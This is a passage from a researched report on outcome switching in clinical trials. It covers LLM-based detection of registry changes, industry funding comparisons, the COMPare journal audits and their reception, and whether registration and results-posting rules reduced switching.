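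In the German sample, 95 of the 161 trials with a changed primary outcome had the same outcome in every registry version and a different one in the paper. This was the most common kind of change, and outsiders can't tell from the registry when the investigators decided on it.

### Detecting changes with language models

Comparing outcomes by hand is slow, and few studies have covered more than several hundred trials. Ramagopalan and colleagues covered 89,204 trials, but only by counting nearly every edit, however trivial. Two groups at the 2025 Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing, used OpenAI's language models to judge what an edit meant.

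In *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues studied 27,227 trials of FDA-regulated drugs that started between 2008 and 2022 and were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before they began. They used GPT-4o to compare each trial's entry at its start with the final one, and found a meaningful change to the primary outcome in 40.7% of trials. An outcome was added in 14.1%, removed in 11.5%, and substantially modified, such as by changing the time frame, in 33.4%.

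Bulovic and colleagues checked the model against 100 records that people had labeled. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of real changes that the model found with the share of its reported changes that were real. Out of a perfect score of 1, the model scored 0.88 for additions and 0.81 for removals, but only 0.67 for modifications. A model would score 0.67 if it missed a third of the real modifications and a third of those it reported were false. Since modifications were by far the largest category, the 40.7% is a rough estimate.

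In *Using GPT to Identify Changes in Clinical Trial Outcomes Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, Ying, Vorland and colleagues split the work of finding changed outcomes into 16 tasks. They gave each task to three models (GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini) and used the majority answer. They developed their instructions for the models on 225 trials and tested them on another 150, which had a total of 1,459 primary and other outcomes. The models matched outcomes between the first and final versions with 99.8% accuracy. Their accuracy in detecting changes to an outcome's details ranged from 87% for how the results were aggregated to 95% for the time point.

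These accuracies can't be compared with F1 scores, because accuracy also counts the unchanged details that the models correctly did not flag. They are also preliminary, since the two people who checked the answers had not yet resolved their disagreements. The gain in speed is clearer, as the models took about 2 minutes per trial, while a person needed 27 minutes just to check their answers. Ying and colleagues suggest that editors use the method to find likely discrepancies and review those by hand, which seems sensible given the error rate. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

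### Whether companies switch more often

The evidence is mixed on whether companies switch outcomes more often than other sponsors. The table gives the share of trials with a changed primary outcome. The percentages for Chan, Chen and the oncology sample are calculated from each study's counts by funding source.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Industry trials | Other trials |
|---|---|---|---|
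| Holst and colleagues | Registry versions | 47% | 14% |
| Bulovic and colleagues | Registry versions | 48% | 33% |
| Chan and colleagues | Protocol and article | 55% (31 of 56) | 43% (20 of 46) |
| Chen and colleagues | Registry and article | 20% (26 of 132) | 37% (49 of 132), publicly funded |
| Oncology sample | Registry and article | 10% (11 of 112) | 22% (9 of 41), non-profit |

The oncology sample comes from *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017). It covers 216 cancer drug trials published in 2015 whose primary outcome was a surrogate, meaning a measure such as tumor response that stands in for how long patients live. After adjustment for other features of the trials, the odds of switching in for-profit trials were 0.22 times those in non-profit trials. That figure probably exaggerates the gap,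 because the unadjusted odds ratios match the raw counts only if the non-profit group includes 14 trials with no stated funding, half of which had switched. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the table's counts about 5% of the time.

Other studies support this pattern. Companies look worse when researchers compare versions of a registry entry, but the same or better when they compare the registry with the article. Jones and colleagues found nine studies that made the second comparison by funding source. Eight found no significant difference, and one found fewer discrepancies in industry trials. In one set of German trials, Holst and colleagues found that industry sponsors changed their registry entries far more often, but funding was not significantly associated with differences between the latest entry and the publication. In the Danish protocols, the gap of 12 percentage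 points could easily be due to chance.

One possible explanation, suggested by Holst and colleagues, is that companies keep their registry entries more up to date. Suppose a company and a university team each change a primary outcome halfway through a trial and publish the new one. The company updates its registry entry, but the university team doesn't. Comparing versions of each registry entry would reveal only the company's change, while comparing the latest entry with the article would reveal only the university team's.

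This can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues and the oncology study used the original registry entry, so a company that updated its entry would still have been counted as switching outcomes. Some of the difference may come from what counts as a change. Holst and colleagues included added detail, whereas Chen and colleagues counted only outcomes that were new, missing, relabeled or measured at a different time. If companies mostly edit their entries to add detail, they would show more changes under the first definition but not the second. But Ramagopalan and colleagues found that industry funding was associated with more changes even when they counted only clear ones. The odds were 4.9 times as high in multiple sclerosis trials and 1.8 times as high in diabetes trials.

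Late registration could also hide changes, because a team that registers its trial after settling on a final outcome leaves no earlier version to compare. If university teams do this more often than companies, comparisons of registry versions will make the university teams look too good. Bulovic and colleagues studied only trials registered before they started, and found a much smaller gap between industry and other trials than Holst and colleagues did. That fits this explanation, although the two samples differ in other ways.

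Comparisons with articles have the opposite weakness, because they leave out unpublished trials. A company unhappy with a result can keep the whole trial out of the journals, as may have happened with some of the 8 unpublished gabapentin trials. It may then have less reason to switch outcomes in the trials it does publish. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado raise this possibility, along with the possibility that companies plan their trials better. The medical field may matter too. Companies often run cancer trials to win approval from a regulator that will hold them to the planned outcome, so they have a reason not to change it.

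Companies seem to edit registered outcomes more often than other sponsors, but these studies don't show that companies publish switched outcomes more often. A fair test would start from the outcome registered before enrollment, follow every trial whether or not it reached a journal, and count the same kinds of change for all sponsors. Doing this by hand would be very slow. Both groups working with language models propose extending their methods from registry entries to published articles, which would make such a test much faster.

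## The COMPare audits of five medical journals

In late 2015 a team at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine began a project called COMPare. They checked trials as leading journals published them, wrote to the journal about each one with misreported outcomes, and kept a record of the replies. Most studies of outcome switching instead publish an overall rate years after the trials appeared and leave the articles uncorrected. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes the audit and the editors' responses. A companion paper with the same main title (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the replies from the trialists, the researchers who ran the trials.

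### How the team checked each trial

The audits covered every randomized trial published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 in five journals: the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, *The BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* (*Annals*). All five were on a public list of journals endorsing CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting trials. Under CONSORT, authors should report every outcome they specified in advance, and declare and explain any change they made after the trial began.

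For each trial, the team worked through these steps:

1. One researcher, usually a medical student, looked for a public protocol from before the trial began, or a later one with a change log that showed the original outcomes. If there was none, the researcher used the registry entry as it stood before the trial began.
2. The same researcher listed the outcomes in that document and searched the article and its appendices for each one. The coding sheet recorded outcomes that were missing, outcomes that had moved between primary and secondary, and new outcomes that the authors had not identified as new.
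3. A second researcher checked the sheet, and a senior academic then repeated the whole exercise in a meeting.
4. If there were discrepancies, the team sent the journal a short letter describing them. They had to meet the journal's deadline, which was two weeks after publication at *The Lancet* and three at NEJM.
5. The team posted the coding sheet online, where authors and editors could look for mistakes.

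This took between one and seven hours per trial.

The audit measured whether authors disclosed changes to their outcomes, not whether the changes were justified. The team counted an outcome as correctly reported if the authors had declared the change, whatever the reason for it. The team's letters did not discuss the authors' motives or whether the discrepancy could harm patients.

### What the team found

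| | *Annals* | *The BMJ* | *JAMA* | *The Lancet* | NEJM | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 5 | 3 | 13 | 24 | 22 | 67 |
| Trials with a public pre-trial protocol | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 19 | 29 |
| Primary outcomes correctly reported | 4 of 9 | 1 of 4 | 18 of 22 | 24 of 34 | 27 of 28 | 74 of 97 (76%) |
| Secondary outcomes correctly reported | 15 of 49 | 26 of 36 | 78 of 111 | 141 of 218 | 190 of 404 | 450 of 818 (55%) |
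| New outcomes not declared as new | 32 | 25 | 53 | 192 | 63 | 365 |
| Letters sent | 5 | 2 | 11 | 20 | 20 | 58 |
| Letters published | 5 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 23 |

Authors left out 19 of the 97 primary outcomes and demoted another four to secondary. These 23 outcomes came from 13 trials, or 19% of the sample. The median in the 2015 review by Jones and colleagues was higher, at 31%, but the studies in that review also counted newly introduced outcomes. When authors in the COMPare sample added an outcome, they told readers it was new only 14% of the time, and more than half of those disclosures were in *JAMA*.

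The team found something to correct in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). This figure makes reporting look worse than it was, because the average trial had about 14 prespecified outcomes and the team sent a letter over even a single undeclared omission or addition. Some discrepancies were substantial. In the Retraction Watch interview *Top journals give mixed response to learning published trials didn't proceed as planned* (2016), team member Henry Drysdale cited a kidney cancer trial in NEJM that reported only 4 of its 10 prespecified outcomes. The authors declared two of the omissions but not the other four, which included patients' anxiety and depression at six months.

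The count of 365 new outcomes also has to be interpreted carefully, because the team counted each time point as a separate outcome. One trial in *The BMJ* measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years without specifying the time points in advance. The team counted 21 new outcomes there, which must be most of the 25 at that journal. The trial's authors objected that this exaggerated the switching. The team's rule makes sense in general, since authors could report only the time points that favor a treatment. But these authors reported all of theirs in one table, so their objection is fair.

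### How the editors responded

NEJM's editors rejected all 20 letters. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues later published the correspondence, in which deputy editor Dan Longo wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT." He also said NEJM lacked the space to report every secondary outcome. This is a weak excuse, because authors reported 63 undeclared new outcomes in the same articles, and online appendices have no such limit.

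Longo also argued that "any interested reader can compare the published article, the trial registration and the protocol." This argument was stronger for NEJM than for the other journals, since 19 of its 22 trials had a public pre-trial protocol. But few doctors will spend hours checking one article, and many probably assume that the editors already have. NEJM authors did correctly report 27 of their 28 primary outcomes, the best rate of the five journals, so readers were much more likely to miss a secondary result than the result by which the researchers had planned to judge the trial.

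NEJM also gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of ASTRAL-1, a hepatitis C trial. COMPare's answers are mostly convincing. For example, COMPare pointed out that the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. But one discrepancy the team emphasized seems minor. The number of patients who stopped taking the drug because of side effects was a primary outcome in the registry but a secondary one in the article. Drysdale told Retraction Watch that the switch significantly changed the meaning of the results, yet the article gave the number, 1 of 624 patients, in the first sentence of its safety section.

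*JAMA* didn't publish any of the 11 letters the team sent it either. Its letters editor, Jody Zylke, said that staff already checked articles against protocols, and that errors in a registry were mainly a problem for the people who ran it. She would consider letters about major discrepancies, such as a switch between primary and secondary outcomes, but not ones that only pointed out missing secondary outcomes. She also found the team's letters repetitive and too vague. Goldacre (2016), in *JAMA reject correction letters on all trials they have misreported*, replied that the journal's 400-word limit left no room to list every discrepancy. The team still rewrote its later letters to name each misreported outcome, and *JAMA* rejected those too.

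Zylke's priorities are reasonable, because a missing primary outcome matters more than a missing secondary one. But she wanted to compare articles with the final protocol, including all its amendments. Researchers can amend a protocol long after a trial begins, and they may not explain much about why. In one *JAMA* trial, they changed the analysis of the secondary outcomes two years after the start, and the only reason in the change log was "Incorporating Dr Israel's comments."

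*The Lancet*'s editors published 16 of the 20 letters, usually with a reply from the trialists. The letters took an average of 150 days to appear, although the journal gives correspondents two weeks to write. The editors never said whether they thought the articles had reported their outcomes correctly, even when the team asked them directly.

*The BMJ* posted both of the letters it received from COMPare online. It issued a formal correction to one trial, which tested computerized therapy for depression, but did not correct the other trial it had misreported. This was the only formal correction of outcome reporting among the 58 trials.

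### How the trialists responded

Trialists replied to 20 of the 23 published letters. Eight teams admitted a specific discrepancy, but six of them added caveats or made further mistakes about how to report outcomes. Three teams said their error was failing to update the registry to match the article. Such an update would have hidden the change from anyone who read only the latest registry entry.

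The depression trial team in *The BMJ* first replied that their only deviation was to recruit 691 patients instead of 600, which COMPare's letter had not mentioned. Three weeks later, they accepted that "by rule, we have failed to be entirely transparent" about a change to the primary outcome. In *The Lancet*, a breast cancer research team said they had not fully described two of their three primary outcomes because of the word limit. Their article contained 16 new outcomes.

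Goldacre and colleagues suggest, without claiming to know, that the trialists both misunderstood the rules and were trying to deflect criticism. They suggest that researchers have little reason to learn the rules because they expect to face only one round of criticism. The editors gave researchers some grounds to expect this by printing only two of the follow-up letters that the COMPare team wrote to correct errors in the trialists' replies.

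### How strictly prespecification should bind

*Annals* published all five of COMPare's letters as online comments, but its editors also wrote an 850-word critique of the project. In *Where does Annals of Internal Medicine stand on outcome switching?* (2016), Goldacre reproduces the critique in full, answers it passage by passage, and complains that the editors signed it only as "The Editors." But the journal's record of the critique, *Discrepancies between prespecified and reported outcomes* (2016), lists seven editors and their financial interests.

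The editors mainly argued that an outcome can be bad even if researchers chose it in advance. They wrote that although prespecification is important, "it is not an altar at which to worship." Researchers can use it to defend measuring a biomarker when they could have measured patients' health. The editors said they therefore sometimes ask authors to improve on the planned methods or put less emphasis on a misleading outcome. They added that trials often change for good reasons, such as a request from an ethics committee, a shortage of events, or comments from peer reviewers.

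Goldacre replied that COMPare did not object to changes, only to authors who failed to declare them. This is a good answer, because authors can replace a poor planned outcome and say so. The editors' example of changes requested by peer reviewers also works against them. Reviewers have read the results by the time they ask for a different outcome, so their request can't be independent of the data. The change may still improve the article, but readers need to know about it even more than about a change that researchers made while blinded. The editors said that they ask authors to label such additions as post hoc. By COMPare's count, authors had labeled 2 of the 34 new outcomes in *Annals* trials.

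#### Registry quality

The editors also complained that registry entries are often "outdated, vague or erroneous," and said they relied mainly on protocols. COMPare preferred protocols too, but 38 of the 67 trials, including all five in *Annals*, had no public protocol dated before the trial began. For those trials, the registry was the only public source that could show what the researchers had planned.

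The editors were right that many registry entries are vague, including the one for CASCADE, a trial they published. CASCADE tested the effects of moderate drinking in people with type 2 diabetes, and one of its registered primary outcomes was "glycaemic control." The COMPare team took this to mean HbA1c, a standard measure of average blood sugar over recent months. The editors said that the authors had interpreted it differently. The article presented fasting glucose and HOMA-IR, an index of insulin resistance, as primary outcomes, and both were significant. It presented HbA1c and fasting insulin as secondary outcomes, and neither was significant.

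Fasting glucose is a defensible reading of "glycaemic control," but HOMA-IR is much less so. The authors may have chosen both measures before they saw any results, but the registry entry was too vague to rule out that they picked the two that gave favourable results. This is the closest COMPare came to showing that results had influenced a choice of outcome, although four measures in one trial are not much evidence.

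Vague registry entries are a reason to write better ones, but they don't justify relying on protocols that outsiders can't read. When the COMPare team asked for the protocol of another *Annals* trial, which the article described as available on request, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* then corrected that statement. In April 2016 the journal began requiring authors to submit their protocols for publication. Lewis reports in *Journal to Publish Clinical Trial Protocols* that the rule also covers any changes to the protocol. The editors told journalists that they had planned the rule before COMPare raised its concerns.

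#### The deadline for choosing an outcome

The editors had a stronger case on timing. COMPare accepted only outcomes specified before the trial began, but researchers who change an outcome after that date may still not have seen any results. In a trial of acupuncture and posture lessons for neck pain, the registry listed pain at 3, 6 and 12 months as the primary outcome. More than a year after the trial began, but two years before the results appeared, the researchers published a protocol that named only the 12-month measure. COMPare marked the 12-month outcome as incorrectly reported. The researchers should have declared the change in the article, but the public protocol makes it unlikely that they chose the 12-month measure because of the final results.

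The investigators in PATHWAY-2, a blood pressure trial in *The Lancet*, made a similar argument. They said they had published their analysis plan and registered every reported outcome before unblinding. If so, they could not have picked their outcomes by comparing the treatments. However, the COMPare team found one list of outcomes in the registry in February 2015, a second in July, and a third in the protocol of June 2015. Conflicting lists weaken the protection a dated record should give, because investigators can later follow whichever one suits them.

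COMPare's deadline is still reasonable for disclosure, because outsiders can usually find out when a trial began but often have to take the researchers' word for when they saw the data. However, the deadline is too strict as a measure of bias, since some of COMPare's 756 discrepancies probably involved changes that no result could have influenced.

#### Critics on both sides

An experienced trialist who commented on the Retraction Watch interview thought COMPare was discouraging researchers from reporting unexpected findings. He had spent seven years on one trial and thought it would be wrong to stop analyzing the data after the primary outcome. Another commenter answered that researchers who test 5,000 genes for a link to a cancer have to say how many they tested, or readers can't trust the p-values. Goldacre replied that COMPare had no objection to new outcomes if authors labeled them.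 That settles most of the disagreement, because other researchers can still test a labeled finding.

Commenting on Goldacre's post about *JAMA*, a reader argued that COMPare and CONSORT were too lenient because authors could replace any planned analysis as long as they gave a reason, however poor. The reader cited PACE, a trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome. Patients could join the trial if they scored 65 or less out of 100 for physical function, but the researchers later set the threshold for recovery at 60. A patient could therefore get slightly worse and still meet that part of the definition of recovery. The reader wanted researchers to always report the planned analysis and add any new one beside it.

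Requiring researchers to report the original outcome as well as disclose the change is better than requiring disclosure alone. Reporting both is easy now that journals publish appendices online, and it lets readers see whether the change affected the conclusion. The remdesivir researchers, for example, kept their original primary outcome as the key secondary outcome. Under COMPare's coding, they could have dropped it and still counted as reporting it correctly, as long as they declared the change.

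#### The right to reply

The *Annals* editors also handled the dispute poorly. Under four of the five letters, they posted a comment saying the team's points did not "merit a response." Goldacre (2016) points out in *Breaches of publication ethics at Annals?* that, under international guidance, medical editors should ask authors to respond to substantial criticism. The editors later said they had not meant to discourage authors from replying. They also printed their own critique in the journal but restricted the team's 450-word answer to the online comments on a single trial. Even if the editors had been right on every technical point, most of their readers would have seen only one side.

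### Limits of the audits

COMPare covered 67 trials from six weeks of 2015, all in prestigious journals. The figures for individual journals are unreliable, especially for *The BMJ*, which published only three trials in that time. The team gave up its plan to keep monitoring new trials because of the workload and because journals rejected most of its letters. It later began to reassess the same five journals, but the 2019 papers contain no results from that work.

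The sample included trials of hand washing and acupuncture as well as antiviral drugs, and the team did not report separate figures for companies. COMPare therefore doesn't show whether sponsors misreport trials of their own products more often than other researchers do. The team also did not test whether undeclared changes tended to turn a nonsignificant result into a significant one, or whether they altered a trial's conclusion. It counted a questionnaire that researchers forgot to report the same way as a primary outcome they dropped because it had failed.

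The COMPare researchers were also judging a dispute to which they were a party. They decided which replies to their own letters were mistaken, and they concluded that editors had identified no genuine coding errors. Two of them disclose that they had previously worked with *The BMJ* on a transparency campaign, and the team praised that journal's response most. The letters and coding sheets are public, so readers can check the researchers' judgments, and the documents they quote support them on most of the factual points above.

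The COMPare team acknowledges two coding errors among the 756 discrepancies. The true number could be higher, because journals published only 23 of the team's 58 letters, and researchers on the other trials had no published letter to answer. The team's blog was less careful than its papers. In a post on *JAMA*, Goldacre wrote that researchers never reported 70 of 105 prespecified secondary outcomes, whereas the later paper says that they correctly reported 78 of 111. Even allowing for later changes to the data, he probably gave the number of reported outcomes as the number of missing ones.

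Goldacre and colleagues prespecified COMPare's outcomes, then added two more at the end of the study and disclosed the additions in their paper. One was the share of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome, which they needed to compare their results with earlier studies. The other was the share with a public pre-trial protocol, added because editors had argued that protocols were more reliable than registries.

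The COMPare team was less strict with two of its own four original primary outcomes. One was the proportion of letters that journals published in print, but the 40% in the results includes letters that appeared only online. In print, the figure was 18 of 58, or 31%. The other was the proportion of all reported outcomes that were new and undeclared. The results section gives the number per trial instead, though the proportion can be calculated from the paper's other figures as about 38%. Neither difference changes the paper's conclusions, but by COMPare's own standard the team should have declared both.

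## Registration rules and whether they reduced switching

For more than half of the trials in the COMPare audits, a registry entry was the only public record of the planned outcomes. Had those trials run before 2000, most would have left no public record of their plans. Since then, lawmakers, journal editors and regulators have introduced rules on registering trials and posting results, partly in the hope that researchers will keep to outcomes they have announced publicly. The rules have produced a large public record, but it is much less clear that they have reduced outcome switching.

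### What each rule requires

| Rule | Start | Main requirement | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalTrials.gov, under a US law of 1997 | 2000 | Register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases | No penalties |
| Journal editors' condition | 2005 | Register before the first patient enrolls | Editors can refuse the article |
| US law of 2007 and its Final Rule | 2007; rule in force from 2017 | Register most trials and post results within a year | FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) |
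| EU Clinical Trials Regulation | 2022; all active trials from 2025 | Run the trial through one EU database and post results within a year | National authorities |
| SPIRIT and CONSORT | Latest versions 2025 | State outcomes in the protocol (SPIRIT); report them, and any changes, in the article (CONSORT) | Journals, if they choose |

Journal editors gave researchers their first strong reason to register trials. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the editors of *NEJM*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, announced that for trials that began enrolling from July 2005, its members would publish the results only if the researchers had registered the trial before enrolling the first patient.

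In 2007 Congress extended the legal duty to register to most trials of drugs and devices. It covers trials that have a link to the US and test FDA-regulated products, according to a law firm's briefing, Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026). Phase 1 trials (the first small safety tests of a drug in people) and small feasibility studies of devices are exempt. Sponsors must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, a looser deadline than the journals set. They must also post results within a year of the primary completion date. This applies even if the FDA never approves the product, according to National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026).

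The duty to post results matters more for outcome switching than the duty to register. Sponsors must post tables of the results for each primary and secondary outcome, along with side effects. In the migraine example, the company would have to post the figures for migraine days even if its article was all about painkiller use at week 8. Anyone who looked up the trial would find the failed primary outcome. But Greenberg Traurig notes that the law sets no requirements for how sponsors design or conduct their trials. The law also doesn't stop them from editing a registered outcome, and it doesn't govern what they write in a journal.

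The EU Regulation goes further by requiring sponsors to get approval before making a "substantial modification" to a trial, meaning one likely to affect patients' safety or rights or the reliability of the data. A new primary outcome would normally count. Mondaq's *Clinical Trials Regulation In Ireland And The EU* reports that the transition from the older EU rules ended on 31 January 2025, and sponsors have since had to manage every active trial through a single database, the Clinical Trials Information System.

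SPIRIT and CONSORT are guidelines, so they bind researchers only as far as journals require. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current 30-item checklist. Authors should disclose and explain any major change they made once the trial was under way, including outcomes and analyses they had not planned in advance. They should also give the registration date, say where readers can find the protocol and statistical analysis plan, and label any additional analysis as prespecified or post hoc.

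Another item concerns vague outcomes. For each outcome, authors should specify what they measured, how they expressed it (for example, as a change since the start), how they combined patients' results, and which time point they used. An author who followed this item could not write just "CD4 count," which Evans showed could mean four different things.

However, the checklist item on changes requires authors to give a reason, but not to say when they made the change or whether they had seen any results by then. Readers need both facts to judge whether the results influenced the change.

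### What a drug regulator adds

All of these rules concern what researchers tell the public. A drug regulator gets more information, and gets it earlier. A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the US must first send the FDA its protocol, and report any later changes to it. Before an important trial, it can also ask the FDA to agree in writing that the design and the primary outcome would support an application for approval. When the company applies, it hands over the analysis plan and the patient data. FDA statisticians can then rerun the analysis and check how the drug did on the original outcome. If the trial failed, the FDA can refuse approval, in which case the company can't market the drug for that use.

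This gives a company a strong reason to keep to its plan, although the FDA can be too strict, as it arguably was with aspirin.

The FDA reviews only the trials that a company submits to support an application, so a company can avoid that review by not applying. The makers of gabapentin did not apply for approval of the drug for migraine, so doctors read trial reports that no regulator had checked against the protocols.

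Reviewers also have to use judgment, and outsiders may disagree with it. For example, the FDA accepted CIT-MD-18 as support for approving escitalopram even though Forest had breached its own analysis plan.

Until recently, the public saw little of the FDA's reasoning for rejecting a drug. BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* reports that the agency began publishing its rejection letters in July 2025, starting with more than 200. The FDA often blacks out passages to protect intellectual property, but Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, told BioSpace that companies can no longer easily misrepresent why the FDA rejected a drug.

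### Kaplan and Irvin's before-and-after study

Kaplan and Irvin (2015) provide the most striking evidence that registration changed trial results, in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. They looked for every large trial of a drug or dietary supplement for cardiovascular disease that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government body, funded between 1970 and 2012. They counted a trial as large if its direct costs exceeded $500,000 a year. They chose large trials because investigators nearly always publish them, so unpublished failures could not distort the comparison much.

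In a set of 55 trials, 17 of the 30 published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onward (8%). Investigators had registered all 25 later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, but none of the earlier 30.

Kaplan and Irvin attribute the earlier success rate to investigators' freedom to measure many things and present the most successful one as the main result. Their best evidence is that in 12 of the 25 later trials, investigators reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 trials, depending on whether those 12 include the two that succeeded on their primary outcome. That would be a success rate of 48% to 56%, close to the earlier 57%.

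This shows that the later investigators could have switched outcomes, but not that the earlier ones did, though there are some signs of it. Seven of the 30 earlier articles did not specify a primary outcome, so Kaplan and Irvin must have inferred one. They also list heart attacks as the primary outcome of the Physicians' Health Study, the aspirin trial, and count the trial as a success. According to Evans, its primary outcome was total mortality, for which Kaplan and Irvin record no significant effect. At least one of the 17 successes may therefore depend on an outcome other than the planned one.

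#### What else changed around 2000

A before-and-after comparison can show that results changed, but it can't isolate the cause. To do that, Kaplan and Irvin would have needed unregistered trials from the same years as the registered ones. In their sample, registration coincides exactly with publication in 2000 or later, so anything else that changed around then could equally explain the fall. They acknowledge this and do not claim that registration caused the fall.

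Kaplan and Irvin consider several other explanations for the trend. The share of trials using placebos hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after), so a shift toward comparing new treatments with effective drugs is unlikely to explain it. They accept that improvements in ordinary care for heart patients, which left less room for any new treatment to help, could account for some of the trend. They think it unlikely that researchers were running out of effective new drugs, because nearly all the trials tested treatments that others had already studied and the FDA had approved.

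That argument is weak because a drug that works for one purpose can fail at another. Five of the 25 later trials tested estrogen in women, alone or with other treatments, and none found a benefit. One mistaken idea about hormones and heart disease therefore accounts for more than a fifth of the 23 trials that did not succeed.

The kind of outcome changed too. In Kaplan and Irvin's tables, about 16 of the 30 earlier trials had a surrogate such as blood pressure, weight or artery width as the primary outcome, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Most of the later trials counted heart attacks, deaths and similar events, which are usually harder to improve. This can't be the main reason successes became rarer, because they also fell among trials that counted events, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

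#### The dates of the registry

The dates are a more serious problem for the registration explanation. Kaplan and Irvin write that investigators had to declare their primary outcome once ClinicalTrials.gov was running. But Ramagopalan and colleagues note that the registry had no field for the primary outcome until late 2004. Investigators had published 13 of the 25 later trials by the end of that year, and only one of the 13 showed a benefit. The success rate had therefore fallen sharply before the registry had that field.

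Kaplan and Irvin also counted a trial as preregistered if it was registered before publication, even if the trial had already begun. Funding for 18 of the 25 trials started before the registry opened, in two cases as early as 1991. Two of the trials were published in 2000, the year the registry opened, so their investigators could only have registered them near the end.

Something other than the public registry probably caused most of the early fall. One candidate is the involvement of NHLBI, the institute that paid for the trials. Investigators had initiated most of the earlier trials themselves, whereas NHLBI was directly involved in designing and running nearly 80% of the later ones. If institute staff knew the protocol and worked on the trial, investigators would have struggled to change the outcome unnoticed, with or without a registry. Prespecification would still have worked in that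 case, but through a funder who knew the protocol rather than through public disclosure. Kaplan and Irvin's data cannot separate this explanation from better care or less promising treatments.

#### Public funding

Kaplan and Irvin say that their conclusions may not extend to trials sponsored by industry. NHLBI, a public institute, had no product to sell. Companies contributed money or medications to 23 of the 25 later trials, but NHLBI still mainly funded or administered them.

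*How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases be Improved?* examined heart disease trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov with at least 300 participants. Of those with disclosed results, 30 of 55 industry-funded trials (55%) met their primary objective, compared with 7 of 28 other trials (25%). The industry figure is a reason for caution because it is almost the same as the NHLBI figure from before registration.

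This doesn't show that companies switched outcomes. The count includes non-inferiority trials, in which a new treatment only has to be about as good as the old one, and companies may invest in drugs with better prospects. Sponsors had also disclosed results for only 83 of the 344 trials in the study, so some failures may be missing. But registration clearly did not lower industry's success rate to 8%.

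### Other evidence on whether switching fell

Kaplan and Irvin measured how often trials succeeded, which is only an indirect sign of switching. A direct test would use the same method to compare the rate of switching before and after registration. The studies described earlier cover both periods but used different methods. Chan and colleagues found a rate of 62% in Danish trials from the mid-1990s, and Chen and colleagues found 33% in a sample of trials from 2011 to 2015.

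The two studies differ too much to show that registration halved the problem. Chan and colleagues worked from confidential protocols, which are usually more detailed than registry entries and so reveal more discrepancies. Chen and colleagues examined only trials that had a clear outcome in the registry before they ended, and whose teams were probably more careful than average. Still, the later figure shows that switching remained common years after the journals adopted their condition, even among researchers who had registered on time.

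The evidence on reporting guidelines is larger but has a similar weakness. Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials. Articles in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete than articles in other journals on 25 of the 27 checklist items examined. But the review compared different journals, and those that endorse CONSORT may attract more careful authors. Hopewell and colleagues, who maintain the guideline, accept that this evidence cannot prove a causal effect. More complete reporting also doesn't guarantee honest reporting of outcomes, since all five journals in the COMPare audits endorsed CONSORT.

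### Late registration and missing results

If registration has had less effect than its supporters hoped, one reason may be that many researchers have not complied. A registry entry protects against switching only if researchers make it before they have results and state the outcome clearly. Mathieu and colleagues sampled trials from three years after journals began requiring registration. Researchers had met both conditions in fewer than half of these trials, yet well-known journals published them all.

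Missing results are the other gap. If a sponsor never fills in the results tables, a reader who suspects that an article left out an outcome has nowhere to look up the figure. An internal FDA analysis (2026) found that 29.6% of trials that are highly likely to fall under the US reporting law and are past their deadline have no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The 29.6% doesn't include trials whose sponsors posted results late, so the share that broke the one-year rule must be higher.

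On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Some of the trials had public funding, and some sponsors may have submitted results but not finished the registry's quality review. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time, accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results. Some surely do, but the FDA's figure doesn't separate them from sponsors who were merely slow or disorganized.

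Reporting appears to have become faster over the longer term. *Update on the clinical trial landscape*, an analysis of ClinicalTrials.gov from 2000 to 2020, found that the median time to post results fell from 29 months for trials started in 2007 to 12 months for those started in 2015 and 10 months for those started in 2020. The 2020 figure is probably too low, because slower sponsors had not yet had time to post and the results already online would have come mostly from the quickest.

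The record in Europe is no better. *In Europe, Results of Half of Clinical Trials Are Published in Breach of Disclosure Rules* (2026), an article in the Russian trade newspaper Pharmvestnik, relays a STAT News report on the first check of the new EU database. Sponsors had posted results on time for 49.6% of trials, and full results for only 42%. Some had instead uploaded a note that they were still processing the data, well after the deadline. Others had uploaded blank documents or a protocol with no findings, apparently to avoid a penalty for lateness.

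The European Medicines Agency and national regulators responded with automatic reminders, a system for tracking overdue trials, and a promise to publish compliance statistics by the end of 2026. Till Bruckner, who co-wrote the analysis and founded the campaign group TranspariMED, said the agency had ignored requests to show in the database whether each sponsor had met its deadline and to check the quality of what sponsors upload. Quality checks would have caught the blank documents. Mondaq reports that an earlier round of reminders in 2025 led to a substantial increase in posted results.

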